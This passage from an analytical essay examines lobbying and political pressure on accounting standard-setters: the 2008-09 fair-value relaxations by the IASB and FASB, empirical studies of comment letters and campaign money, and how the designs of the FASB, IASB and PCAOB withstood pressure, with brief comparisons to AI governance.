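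The largest banks seem to have been the keenest to use the reclassification option. *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39 on reclassification*, by the audit firm Mazars, found that eleven of twelve European banks had used it. They moved almost €111 billion out of the trading category and €190 billion out of the available-for-sale category, and avoided losses of €13.5 billion. But European securities regulators examined the third-quarter reports of 100 institutions and found that many had not yet used the option, according to IAS Plus' *Most EU financial institutions have not reclassified assets* (2009). Some may have waited for their annual accounts.

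The IASB required banks to disclose what they had moved and how it affected their results, so investors could look for losses that the transfers had kept out of profit. *CFO* reported that the rating agency Moody's considered the revised rule weaker but thought investors could use the disclosures to undo its effect. But a bank that kept a loss out of its profit also avoided deducting it from its regulatory capital. *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, treats the option as regulatory forbearance, meaning that the authorities were lenient with weak banks. The study finds that the option reduced the need for bailouts and spared existing shareholders from dilution, but that the gain in capital was temporary. During the later European debt crisis, CFA Institute's *European Bank Reporting* (2013) warned investors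 that banks could still use reclassified assets to avoid recognising losses.

From the start, many investors had opposed relaxing the rules. In an overnight survey of the CFA Institute's EU members, 79 per cent opposed suspending fair value. One fund manager told Murrall's association that banks would have to write down their toxic assets fully to regain investors' trust.

On 27 October a senior Commission official wrote to the IASB asking it to consider three further issues before the end of the year. Haddrill called the letter "lamentable", and the IASB had not made the requested changes when the committee met two weeks later. Tweedie saw a gap in the board's structure because it had no equivalent of the SEC, which oversaw the FASB. The trustees hoped to fill that gap with a monitoring group of public authorities.

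### The hearing of March 2009 and the FASB's vote

American banks were pressing for relief at the same time. Congress had ordered the SEC's study of fair value in the October 2008 law that created the $700 billion bank rescue. In December the SEC's staff advised against suspending fair value, but recommended issuing more guidance on valuing bonds that hardly traded and reconsidering the rule on other-than-temporary write-downs. The FASB took up both subjects. According to the congressional chronology *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*, it announced on 18 February 2009 that it would not issue guidance until the end of the second quarter.

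That was too slow for Congress. On 5 March Ed Perlmutter, a Colorado Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced a bill to put the FASB under the authority of a wider group of agencies. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the group would have included the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as well as the SEC. Like Lieberman's bill in the fight over stock options, this bill threatened the board's independence on every subject.

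At the hearing on 12 March, Kanjorski said that Congress would have "no other option than to act itself" if the regulators and the FASB did not. Barney Frank, who had argued in 2004 that if Congress overruled the board once, it would do so again, now chaired the full committee. He reminded Herz that expensing options had not caused the disasters people predicted, then demanded quick action on fair value.

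Herz offered to issue new guidance in early April, followed by a short comment period. Kanjorski replied that three bills were pending and guaranteed one of them would become law before then. Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, asked whether the FASB could finish in three weeks. Herz said it probably could, but that he had to talk to his board, where he had one of five votes. Ackerman kept asking until Herz agreed that the board could and would do it.

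*Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule*, a June 2009 Wall Street Journal investigation by Pulliam and McGinty, reported that 31 financial firms and trade groups had formed a coalition to change the rule. Its members spent $27.6 million on lobbying in Washington in the first quarter of 2009 and gave $286,000 to legislators on a key committee, including $18,500 to Kanjorski. The $27.6 million covers all of the members' lobbying, in a quarter when Congress was also dealing with the bank rescue, so nobody can tell how much of it went on accounting. The contributions don't show that anyone changed position for money, since firms often give to politicians who already agree with them.

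The FASB voted on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing. It gave companies more guidance on valuing assets when trading had dried up, but it did not give the banks everything they might have wanted. The board removed an earlier draft's presumption that all sales in an inactive market were distressed unless companies had evidence otherwise (IAS Plus, 2009). The change to the write-down rule was more contentious and passed by three votes to two.

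### One bond under the old rule and the new

The FASB's *Recognition and Presentation of Other-Than-Temporary Impairments* (2009) splits a bond's fall in value into a credit loss and everything else. The credit loss is the bond's cost minus the present value of the cash the bank still expects to collect, discounted at the bond's original rate of return.

Suppose a bank bought a bond at 100 and it now trades at 60. The bank expects to collect cash worth 90, so the credit loss is 10. The other 30 comes from other causes, such as a shortage of buyers. Under the old rule the bank subtracted the full 40 from profit. Under the new one it still shows the 40 on its income statement but moves 30 of it to other comprehensive income, so profit falls by 10. If the bank holds the bond as available for sale, the balance sheet shows it at 60 under both rules.

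The bank may do this only if it doesn't intend to sell the bond and probably won't have to before the price recovers. The old test for avoiding a write-down was stricter, because the bank had to state that it intended to hold the bond until then and was able to.

The 30 also no longer reduced the main measure of a bank's strength. The OCC's *Other-than-Temporary Impairment Accounting* (2009) told national banks that losses in other comprehensive income on such bonds would not reduce Tier 1 capital, the core of the capital that regulators require banks to hold against losses. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of Tier 1 capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and holds $5 billion of bonds like the one above. Leaving tax aside, the old rule reduces its capital by $2 billion and lowers its capital ratio from 8 to 6 per cent. The new rule reduces its capital by $500 million and lowers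 the ratio to 7.5 per cent.

The banks had a better explanation than the opponents of expensing options for why it mattered where a number appeared. Regulators deducted losses reported in profit or loss from a bank's capital but ignored those reported in other comprehensive income, so moving a loss from one to the other could determine whether the bank had to raise money.

Banks could also apply the change retroactively to the first quarter, which had ended two days before the vote, and could restore to retained earnings the non-credit part of earlier write-downs on bonds they still held. According to Pulliam and McGinty, Wells Fargo said that the change had added $4.4 billion to its capital, while Citigroup reported an extra $413 million in first-quarter earnings and the Federal Home Loan Bank of Boston an extra $349 million. Share prices rose on the day of the vote and briefly lifted the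 Dow Jones index above 8,000 (The Washington Times, 2009), but one day's trading during a crisis is poor evidence that the rule made banks safer.

### Did the FASB correct a real flaw?

The best defence of the FASB is that the old rule made no sense for bonds with small expected losses. A bank that expected to collect everything and could wait for the price to recover subtracted nothing from profit, but a bank that expected to lose a single dollar had to subtract the whole fall in price. The two rules compare as follows for a bond bought at 100 that trades at 60.

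| Expected credit loss | Hit to profit, old rule | Hit to profit, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 |

The jump from 0 to 40 explains how $44,000 turned into $87.3 million in Atlanta. It also gave banks a strong reason to insist that they expected no loss at all. The politicians were pointing to a real problem. The SEC's staff had recommended a review of the rule more than two months before the hearing. They had also said that separating credit losses from other losses could give investors useful information about both.

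Thomas Linsmeier and Marc Siegel, the two members who voted against the change, doubted that anyone could split the loss this way. They argued in their published dissent that when buyers are scarce, the resulting discount largely reflects uncertainty about whether borrowers will pay. If they are right, part of the 30 in the example is credit loss. The new rule also makes profit depend on the bank's own forecast. Under the old rule, a bank that cut its estimate of the credit loss from 10 to 5 still reported a loss of 40, but under the new one the same cut raises profit by 5.

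The dissenters also objected that bank capital should be the regulators' responsibility. Treasury & Risk's *Fair Value Twist* (2009) quoted Linsmeier as regretting that the FASB was still taking responsibility for it "rather than having the regulators take this on". The dissenters wanted the income statement to show both parts of the loss, with both counting against profit, so that regulators could decide which part to include in capital. This was practical, since Bailey said yes when Frank asked him at the hearing whether regulators already had discretion over how write-downs affected capital. Herz voted with the majority, although he had testified that it was not a standard-setter's role to dampen the economic effects of honest reporting, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009).

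Like Beresford in the option fight, the dissenters pointed to the savings and loan crisis. They cited a 1991 Treasury report that blamed delayed recognition of losses for the crisis's length and cost. The FASB's change did little harm to investors who looked past profit. Many of them had begun to judge banks by tangible common equity, a stricter measure of a bank's own funds than Tier 1 capital, and the FASB noted that the change had almost no effect on it. The danger was greater for supervisors who relied on Tier 1 ratios.

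Herz told Pulliam and McGinty that the FASB had only moved the subject up its agenda. That is plausible, since the board was already working on the subject, but the hearing clearly determined the date. It is harder to judge how the hearing affected the content of the board's decision. The SEC had already described the split between credit and other losses as promising, so the FASB might have adopted it by the summer anyway. With more time, the board could also have worked out a common solution with the IASB, which the dissenters preferred.

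They warned that if one board relaxed its rules alone, banks would press the other to match the more lenient standard. European governments had already used the American rules this way in October 2008. In 2009 the IASB asked for views on the FASB's change before deciding whether to follow it, and received more than 60 letters, mostly from financial institutions, bank regulators and national standard-setters. According to IAS Plus' *Financial Instruments*, none recommended adopting the change in full. Some respondents wanted limited changes to the international write-down rules, and others wanted the board to leave those rules alone until it finished its broader revision of IAS 39.

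## Surveys and statistical studies of lobbying on accounting standards

Stock options and fair value were two of the most heated disputes in the history of accounting, so they are a poor guide to how often pressure changes a standard. Researchers have studied that question by collecting many episodes of lobbying, counting comment letters, and comparing politicians' actions with the money they received.

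### The record of political fights

Zeff's 2025 survey is the widest collection, with 35 episodes. They include fights over single rules and attempts by companies to take control of the standard-setter itself. *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) also traces how the disputes in the United States ended. Seven of the U.S. disputes since 1990 went as follows.

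| Year | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Investments in marketable securities | Banks forced the FASB to dilute its standard |
| 1995 | Stock options | The FASB gave up on compulsory expensing |
| 1997 | Derivatives and hedging | The FASB approved its standard although banks had appealed to Congress |
| 2001 | Goodwill from mergers | The FASB changed its proposal after a senator intervened |
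| 2004 | Stock options | The FASB made expensing compulsory |
| 2009 | Fair value | The FASB relaxed its rules |
| 2020 | Credit losses | Congress twice postponed the date the rule took effect |

Among the fights Zeff describes, the FASB got the standard it wanted, with no dilution and no delay by Congress, only in 1997 and 2004. These fights are not a representative sample, because Zeff was writing about the more celebrated ones and called his choice of events a personal one. The FASB issued 163 standards between 1973 and 2007, according to *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013), and few of them ever reached Congress.

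Still, Congress gets involved more often than the famous cases suggest. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2018), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*, searched the congressional archive and found 49 bills since 1993 that proposed an alternative accounting treatment. They also expect the FASB to soften some proposals in advance to avoid trouble. A list of fights exaggerates how often the board loses but misses concessions made in advance, and nobody knows which error is larger.

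### A tax credit and a lease test

Congress never passed its bills on stock options, but it did once take an accounting decision away from the standard-setter. The decision concerned the investment tax credit, which Congress created in 1962 to let companies subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. If a machine that will last ten years brings a $1 million credit, a company could add the full $1 million to this year's profit or spread it over the machine's life, adding $100,000 a year.

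The Accounting Principles Board, the FASB's predecessor, favoured spreading the credit because it reasoned that companies earn money by making and selling things, not by buying them. Companies wanted to report the profit at once. The government did too, because higher profits would make the country's leaders look good, as Zeff explained in Corridor Business Journal's *Expert to discuss how politics sway accounting standards*. The board took up the question in 1962, 1967 and 1971, and lost each time. In 1971 Congress legislated on the matter, which prevented the board from acting. Charles Horngren, who served on the board for five years, complained that critics called it timid when the real explanation was usually "no assurance of support from the SEC" (quoted by Zeff).

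Leases show how companies can get around a definition without lobbying. Under the FASB's 1976 standard, a company that leased a machine had to record the machine as an asset and the rent it owed as a debt on its balance sheet if the lease was in substance a purchase. Under one of the four tests, a lease counted as a purchase if the present value of the rent was at least 90 per cent of the machine's fair value.

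For example, a company might lease a $10 million machine for eight years, with rent due at the end of each year. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, rent of $1.57 million a year has a present value of $9.02 million, or 90.2 per cent of the machine's value, while rent of $1.56 million has a present value of $8.96 million, or 89.6 per cent. If the other three tests do not require the lease to be recorded as debt, cutting the rent by $10,000 a year keeps about $9 million of debt off the balance sheet.

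Companies and their advisers routinely drew up leases to fall just under the threshold for putting them on the balance sheet. They did this without writing letters or enlisting a senator, so this kind of pressure doesn't appear in any study of lobbying. The practice continued for decades, until both boards decided in 2016 that most leases belonged on the balance sheet regardless of the threshold. AI developers can respond to a compute threshold in the same way, by planning a training run to end just below it.

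### Who writes to the standard-setter

The usual model of lobbying comes from a 1984 paper by Timothy Sutton. A company lobbies when

p × G > C

where p is the amount by which lobbying raises the chance of changing the rule, G is what the company gains if the rule changes, and C is the cost of lobbying.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a bank $50 million, and a well-researched letter costs $100,000 and raises the chance of stopping the rule by one percentage point. The letter is worth $500,000 to the bank, so the bank writes it. Suppose also that 2,000 investors would each lose $100,000 if the board dropped the rule. Together they have $200 million at stake, four times as much as the bank. But a letter with the same effect would be worth only $1,000 to each of them, so none of them writes. Each would also benefit from a letter somebody else paid for.

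The model therefore predicts that companies will write more often than investors, and that large companies and those with the most to lose will write more often than other companies. Kabir's *The IASB standard-setting literature* reviews 75 empirical studies of the IASB published between 2002 and 2023, and they mostly support these predictions. Companies send the most letters and investors the fewest. When the IASB rewrote its lease standard, companies were more likely to write repeatedly if they were large, profitable, and in industries that kept many leases off the balance sheet. American letters to the IASB peaked between 2007 and 2010, when the SEC was actively considering international standards for American companies, and fell once adoption looked unlikely.

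Companies' written comments also follow their interests. Until the IASB changed its pension standard, companies could leave some pension losses out of their accounts. According to Kabir, Chircop and Kiosse found that companies with large unrecorded losses were more likely to oppose the change.

The evidence is weaker for Sutton's prediction that companies would lobby early, before a board had committed itself to a position. Some studies did find more letters on discussion papers than on the exposure drafts that follow them. Several others found the reverse, perhaps because many companies can't tell how much they stand to lose until they see the full text of a rule.

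Counting letters also misrepresents who takes part, because it misses private contacts. A British survey found that a substantial share of investment firms had used other channels without ever sending a letter, and financial analysts told researchers that they mostly used consultative groups, round tables and discussion forums. Investors therefore take part more than the letters suggest. Companies use private channels too. Belgian companies, for instance, often passed their views to auditors and industry associations. A count of letters thus understates the participation of both groups by unknown amounts.

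The wording of a letter does not reliably show its motive. Giner and Arce, also in Kabir's review, studied letters on the IASB's standard for stock options. As the project went on, companies relied more on accounting concepts and less on arguments about economic consequences, which the board might have dismissed as self-serving. Companies that opposed recording an expense skipped the questions about how to measure it. A researcher who sorted only the late letters by type of argument might have concluded that companies objected mainly on theoretical grounds.

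### Whether companies get their way

Kabir concludes that, with a few exceptions, the IASB's constituents did not unduly influence it, and that no single group systematically captured it. The board often changed its proposals after reading the letters, but it drew on comments from many groups and justified its decisions mainly by its own accounting concepts. Kabir notes that Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar, reached a similar conclusion about the FASB in 2015.

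There is some direct evidence of how the IASB treats the letters it receives. Klein and Fülbier examined the board's meetings on pensions and found that staff and members judged letters by their content and disregarded who sent them. However, Christoph Pelger found that in another of the board's projects, members interpreted the same feedback differently depending on what they already thought accounts were for. The staff also decide how to summarise the letters for the board. During the lease project, they gave weight to investors' views even though few investors had written. But other researchers report that staff and members often set investors' comments aside because they thought investors lacked expertise.

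These findings are reassuring about ordinary comment, but they don't establish how much power companies have. Most studies compare what letter-writers asked for with what the board did, and Sutton's model shows why that comparison can mislead. A company is more likely to write when it thinks it can win. If the board was already leaning towards a change, companies that want it will write and then get what they asked for, so their success rate will be high even if their letters had no effect. The comparison can also understate companies' influence. A company with billions at stake will write even when it has almost no chance, so a low success rate could hide a few very valuable victories.

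Averages over many projects can also hide the few in which a board gives way. Kabir's theory is that the IASB wants above all to survive as the world's standard-setter, so it listens to everyone and yields to pressure mainly when it believes its survival is at risk. The October 2008 amendment fits this theory well. If the theory is right, Kabir's "few exceptions" are the cases of most interest, because a board could be independent in nine projects out of ten and give way in the tenth, which may be the one that matters most to investors and bank supervisors.

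Companies may also have influenced which projects the board took up. Pelger and Spiess studied the IASB's first public consultation on its agenda, in 2011, and found that a small group of regular participants, mostly companies, auditors and national standard-setters from Europe and North America, dominated the responses. The projects that the board then adopted had come from its own advisory council, so Pelger and Spiess suspected that the consultation served largely to justify an existing list. Nobody has yet shown systematically how the board chooses between proposals for its agenda.

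### Campaign money and Congress

Arthur Levitt blamed campaign contributions for the Senate's 1994 resolution on stock options. No study described here tests his claim, but several examine the link between money and accounting in later disputes.

Farber, Johnson and Petroni (2007), in *Congressional intervention in the standard-setting process*, studied the option bill that the House passed in 2004. They hand-collected the option expense disclosed in the 2003 footnotes of 400 companies with active political action committees, through which American companies' employees and owners pool donations to candidates. Bischof and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that companies gave more when they had more at stake in an accounting rule.

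Ramanna's 2008 study was about goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its net assets. Until 2001, American companies could account for a merger in two ways. Suppose a company issues shares worth $1 billion to buy another whose net assets are worth $400 million, both on its books and at current prices. Under the "pooling" method, the extra $600 million never appeared in the accounts. Under the "purchase" method, it became an asset called goodwill, which the company had to write off within 40 years, lowering profit by at least $15 million a year.

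In 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and shorten the maximum period for writing off goodwill to 20 years, which would have doubled the minimum yearly charge in the example to $30 million. Kushner's *The Revision of the Accounting Rules for Business Combinations* recounts the fierce opposition, much of it from people who predicted fewer mergers. In February 2001 the board issued a new draft that still abolished pooling but dropped the yearly charge, so that companies would write goodwill down only if their own tests showed that it had lost value. The company in the example would then have no charge in years without such a loss, instead of at least $30 million every year.

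Ramanna identified 43 members of Congress who had actively supported pooling and found a link between their positions and contributions from companies. Kushner tested the opponents' main argument against data on American mergers and concluded that the accounting rules had not discouraged mergers overall. Kushner's larger complaint is that the FASB had no way to evaluate such predictions, so interest groups could make them with little risk of being proved wrong in time.

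As with the banks' donations in 2009, companies may have given to politicians who already agreed with them. They also tend to give to members of the committees that oversee their industry, who would speak about accounting anyway. To try to separate these explanations, Bischof and colleagues measured each House member's ideology from past votes, on a scale that rises with opposition to government intervention in the economy. They also measured how much of the member's money from political action committees came from companies with an interest in the rule.

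In the option debate, a one standard deviation difference in members' share of such money was associated with an increase of 11.2 percentage points in the chance of supporting the bills, and a one standard deviation difference in ideology with an increase of 11.0 points. In the fair value debate of 2008–2009, the corresponding figures were 4.8 points for money and 21.6 for ideology.

The researchers then compared members who spoke at different times. The companies' interests stayed much the same throughout each debate, but the political meaning of the accounting question changed. In autumn 2008, conservatives could present looser fair value rules as an alternative to bailing out banks with taxpayers' money. By spring 2009 the bailout had passed and only the accounting question remained. Members who spoke against fair value in the autumn had received on average 20.9 per cent of their committee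 money from the financial sector, compared with 38.7 per cent for those who spoke in the spring. The spring speakers were also less conservative as a group.

The option bills showed the opposite pattern. Only the second bill accepted expensing for top executives, which appealed to members who wanted to restrain executive pay. Members who sponsored only the second bill had about the same financial ties to affected companies as the earlier sponsors but were significantly more liberal. This helps explain why so many Democrats supported the bill. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*, Republicans backed it by 197 votes to 22 and Democrats by 115 to 88.

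The timing rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the same experts in Congress spoke up throughout, but it doesn't show that donations bought support. Edward Yingling, then president of the American Bankers Association, later said of the March 2009 hearing on fair value, "We worked that hearing." His remark suggests that lobbyists called on members they already knew, told them what to press for, and secured a hearing at the right moment. Money may have helped build those relationships without changing any member's view of accounting, though the FASB faced the same pressure either way.

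### The people on the board

Allen and Ramanna studied whether it matters who sits on the board, whereas the studies of letters and donations are about outside pressure on it. They collected the backgrounds of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served between 1973 and 2007, and compared them with 149 exposure drafts. They chose drafts because these come out before the public letters arrive and so reflect the members' own views more closely than final standards do.

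To describe each draft they used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. They looked for complaints that a draft would make accounts less reliable, meaning harder to verify, and for statements that it would make them more relevant to investors' decisions. A letter scored

1 − (position of the first such mention ÷ total words)

and zero if it had none. A 2,000-word letter that raised reliability at the 200th word would therefore score 0.9. The assumption is that auditors put their main concerns first.

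Boards with more members from investment banking and investment management proposed standards that auditors considered less reliable and more relevant. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of such members raised the score for lower reliability by about 0.05 and the score for greater relevance by about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. These increases were 74 and 73 per cent of the average scores, which were only 0.07 and 0.04 because most letters mentioned neither subject. This is partly because members from finance tended to propose fair value. A background in auditing made no clear difference. Boards with more donors to the Democratic Party proposed standards that looked more reliable, but this effect disappeared once the researchers took financial backgrounds into account.

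Auditors are not neutral judges, since unreliable numbers can get them sued. They also lobby for themselves, and their letters influence standards "at their very genesis", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors* (2015). Allen and Ramanna therefore had two experienced research assistants, who didn't know the study's purpose, rate the drafts separately. The result for board members from finance held with these ratings, and it also held when the researchers removed each board member in turn, so it didn't depend on any single member.

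The board had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 it had two out of seven, or just under 30 per cent. Fair value was spreading through accounting in the same years, for reasons that may have had little to do with those two members. This is the larger difficulty, and the researchers' controls for stock market conditions don't remove it.

Political beliefs may matter more at the SEC, whose commissioners are presidential appointees with declared parties. In *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation*, Becker and colleagues (2025) used interviews and public material to study commissioners' views on bringing international standards to American companies. They found a partisan divide that stalled the decision.

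If members' backgrounds do affect what a board proposes, they could protect it from capture, because members would follow their own convictions rather than the letters. But Allen and Ramanna point out that the growing financial industry may have helped put its veterans on the FASB. An industry that can influence appointments has less need to write letters, and in most of the studies above its success would look like the board's independent judgement.

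## Institutional comparison: which designs withstood pressure

The rules on who appoints, pays and dismisses a standard-setter's members matter as much as the rules on drafts and comments. The United States has had three accounting standard-setters since 1939, and international standards have come from two.

Survival is weak evidence for a standard-setter's design, because a body can survive by giving way whenever a threat becomes serious. The FASB has lasted 53 years, longer than its two predecessors put together, but it gave way over stock options in 1994. A more useful question is what each protective feature did when someone tested it. Five bodies are too few for statistics, so the evidence consists of particular fights and where the pressure went in each.

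### The part-time bodies and why they failed

The Committee on Accounting Procedure, which the American accountants' association ran from 1939 to 1959, had about twenty members who kept their ordinary jobs. It often dealt with disagreement by letting companies choose among methods, and critics complained that it settled problems one at a time without agreed principles. Zeff describes the standard-setter in the early decades as "a part-time body with a slender staff" and says the SEC intervened actively in its deliberations.

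In 1959 the association responded by creating the Accounting Principles Board, which was supposed to base its rules on research. But its members were still unpaid volunteers, and the largest accounting firms all had partners on it. A partner who voted for an unpopular standard risked annoying his firm's clients. When the board decided in 1962 how companies should record the investment tax credit, several of the large firms announced that they would not hold their clients to the rule. The SEC then accepted the competing method as well as the board's, and the board gave in.

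After more fights, including one over mergers, the association asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to redesign the system. In 1972 the group recommended a small board of full-time, paid members under a separate foundation. The FASB started work the next year.

Also in 1973, accountancy bodies from nine countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee, whose national delegations met part-time. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) calls the committee "a club" for its first quarter-century. Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who wants AI companies to copy the design that followed, writes that the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. The SEC favoured a small board of independent experts, while the European Commission preferred a larger body that represented countries. The SEC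 largely got its way, and the committee's successor, the IASB, began in 2001 with fourteen members, twelve of them full-time, paid by a foundation they did not control.

The Accounting Principles Board and the international committee were replaced because they could not get their rules accepted, and the SEC's attitude was decisive both times. No one had to prove that any of their members had voted to benefit a client.

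### Full-time members

FASB members must cut ties with their previous employers, so an accounting firm's clients can no longer influence the board through a partner who sits on it. When the six largest accounting firms jointly expressed concern about expensing stock options in 1993, they had to write a letter like any other outside party, whereas under the old system their partners would have voted on the rule.

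The rule has held in that narrow sense, but it protects individual members more than it protects the board. Two FASB members dissented when the board retreated on stock options, and two dissented when it relaxed fair value rules in 2009, apparently without suffering for it. The majority still gave in both times because Congress was threatening the board itself.

Zeff describes a "climate of mutual respect and consultation" between the SEC and the new full-time board. But from the 1990s, companies and banks that opposed the board's standards increasingly turned to members of Congress. One explanation is that the redesign removed the easiest way to influence standards, so opponents went to a more powerful institution. Another is that the FASB had begun writing rules that cost companies more, such as those on options and derivatives. Both are probably true, and the history does not show how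 much each contributed.

Although FASB members serve full-time, most still have careers to think about when they leave. The trustees can renew a member's five-year term once, so a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever influences the trustees.

### The foundation

The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation appoint the FASB's members and oversee its finances but have no vote on its standards. This arrangement is meant to stop the board's funders from choosing or rewarding the people who write the rules. It still operates, and in August 2026 the foundation named the board's next chair, who will take over in July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). Neither the President nor the SEC made the choice, although the SEC expects the trustees to discuss appointments with it beforehand.

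Companies responded by putting pressure on the foundation instead. In 1990, after years of complaints from corporate executives, its trustees raised the number of votes the FASB needed to issue a standard from four of seven to five. This made every future standard harder to pass without changing existing rules, because three members could now block a standard instead of four. The trustees reversed the change in 2002.

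The trustees also reduced the board from seven members to five in 2008, officially to make it more efficient, and later restored the two seats. The five-member board relaxed the write-down rule in 2009 by three votes to two. No one can know how two more members would have voted, but the trustees can clearly affect the outcome of a close vote by changing the board's size, without saying anything about accounting.

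In 1996 most of the foundation's trustees came from companies and accounting firms. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, fought the foundation until it agreed to seat more people from outside both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, went further by requiring that most of a recognised standard-setter's trustees have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. The Act sets no similar limit for trustees from companies that prepare accounts. How well a foundation resists pressure therefore depends on the rules for choosing its trustees.

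### The compulsory fee

Before 2002 the FASB relied on donations, mostly from accounting firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. A company that disliked a standard could stop donating. Sarbanes-Oxley removed that option by replacing the donations with a fee that listed companies must pay in proportion to their market value.

The fee ruled out the kind of threat some trustees reportedly made in 1993, but it gave no protection in 2009, when Congress could threaten to change the law that created the fee.

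The IASB has no equivalent because no international body can tax companies. The IASB's foundation relies on contributions from governments, levies that some countries collect, payments from the large accounting firms, and sales. A government that dislikes a standard can still reconsider its contribution.

Credit-rating agencies are a contrasting case. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Because bank and insurance regulators have long used those grades in their capital rules, a grade works much like a technical definition. Since the early 1970s, bond sellers have usually paid for their own ratings and been free to choose the agency, so an agency that insists on a strict grade can lose business to a rival.

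A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that more than 90 per cent of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk status. It also published emails in which rating agency employees worried about losing deals, which shows that they felt the pressure. The downgrades alone cannot show how much competition for fees inflated the ratings, because the fall in house prices would have made honest ratings prove too high as well.

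Companies also fund the FASB, but they cannot take their accounts to a more lenient board. Letting companies choose their evaluator is probably more dangerous than letting them fund it. In 2010, Congress considered ending that choice for some securities by having a public board assign the rating agencies. It asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

### What a public overseer may veto

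A public overseer gives a private standard-setter authority it could not have on its own. It also gives those who lose a decision somewhere to appeal, which may keep them from going to the legislature. How much the overseer can interfere depends on its exact powers, which vary a good deal even within accounting. The comparison below includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect the auditors of listed companies and write the rules those auditors follow.

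| Power | SEC over the FASB | SEC over the PCAOB | Monitoring Board over the IASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose members | No, the trustees do | Yes | No, but it approves the trustees |
| Dismiss members | No | Yes | No |
| Approve each rule | No, but it can refuse to recognise one | Yes | No |
| Control the budget | Reviews the annual fee | Yes | No |

The Monitoring Board dates from 2009, after the IASB's chairman complained that his board lacked an equivalent of the SEC. Its members are public authorities such as the SEC and the European Commission. Gadinis describes its power as only a veto over who sits on the IASB. The veto is indirect, because it approves the foundation's trustees, who choose the IASB's members. The Monitoring Board can ask the IASB to consider a problem but cannot block a standard.

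This limit means less than it seems to, because the European Union can still refuse to endorse a standard for its own companies. The Commission threatened to use that power in October 2008, and the Monitoring Board did nothing to remove it. The Board may help by giving governments a regular way to raise concerns, but it has yet to face a crisis as severe as the one that led to its creation.

The SEC has much more influence over the FASB than the Monitoring Board has over the IASB, but it has protected the FASB inconsistently. The SEC's chairman advised the FASB to retreat on stock options in 1994, and a later chairman backed the same rule against the House of Representatives in 2004. The FASB's formal position was almost the same in both years.

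### The audit regulator in 2025 and 2026

The Act that established the FASB's compulsory fee also established one for the PCAOB. CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) quotes the provision that these fees "shall not be considered public monies of the United States". Congress therefore does not vote on the board's budget each year. But the SEC does approve it, which gives the SEC power over the board, as recent events have shown.

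Congress first tried to abolish the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the board's work and funding to the SEC, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* recounts. Budget bills of this type can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars them from including changes that are essentially about policy. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian decided that the clause broke this rule and would need 60 votes. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, called the decision a severe setback because 60 votes were almost certainly out of reach.

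The SEC did not need a new law to remake the board. Ho (2025), in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*, reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins had forced out the PCAOB's chair and in July invited applications for all five seats. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and the fee by 18.4 per cent. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026), the chair's pay fell by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42 per cent. The board had proposed a cut of 20 per cent. Atkins called the move "a crucial check on the considerable authority that the Board holds over audit firms", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026).

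The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent four decades at EY, one of the four largest audit firms. CFO Dive described the earlier posts of three newcomers, of whom Logothetis was the only career auditor. Mark Calabria came from the White House budget office and Kyle Hauptman from the regulator of credit unions. *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, a commentary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, interpreted the appointments as a shift towards "industry-friendly regulatory priorities".

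The reconstituted board has since proposed rescinding parts of its 2024 quality-control standards, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Its 2027 budget is $350 million, about an eighth below the 2025 figure. The SEC must still approve the budget, as Umesh (2026) noted in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

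Critics of the old PCAOB had a case. Its chair earned $672,676, and its budget had grown by 40 per cent since 2020 while its mission, they argued, had hardly changed. Atkins had voted against its pay rises as far back as 2007, so the pay cut may not have been punishment for the board's recent decisions. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, pointed out that the SEC had also cleared out the board under the first Trump administration and under Biden.

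PCAOB members serve staggered five-year terms so that no single administration can fill every seat at once, but three administrations in a row have replaced most or all of the board early. A standard that depends on the members' judgement can now change with each new administration.

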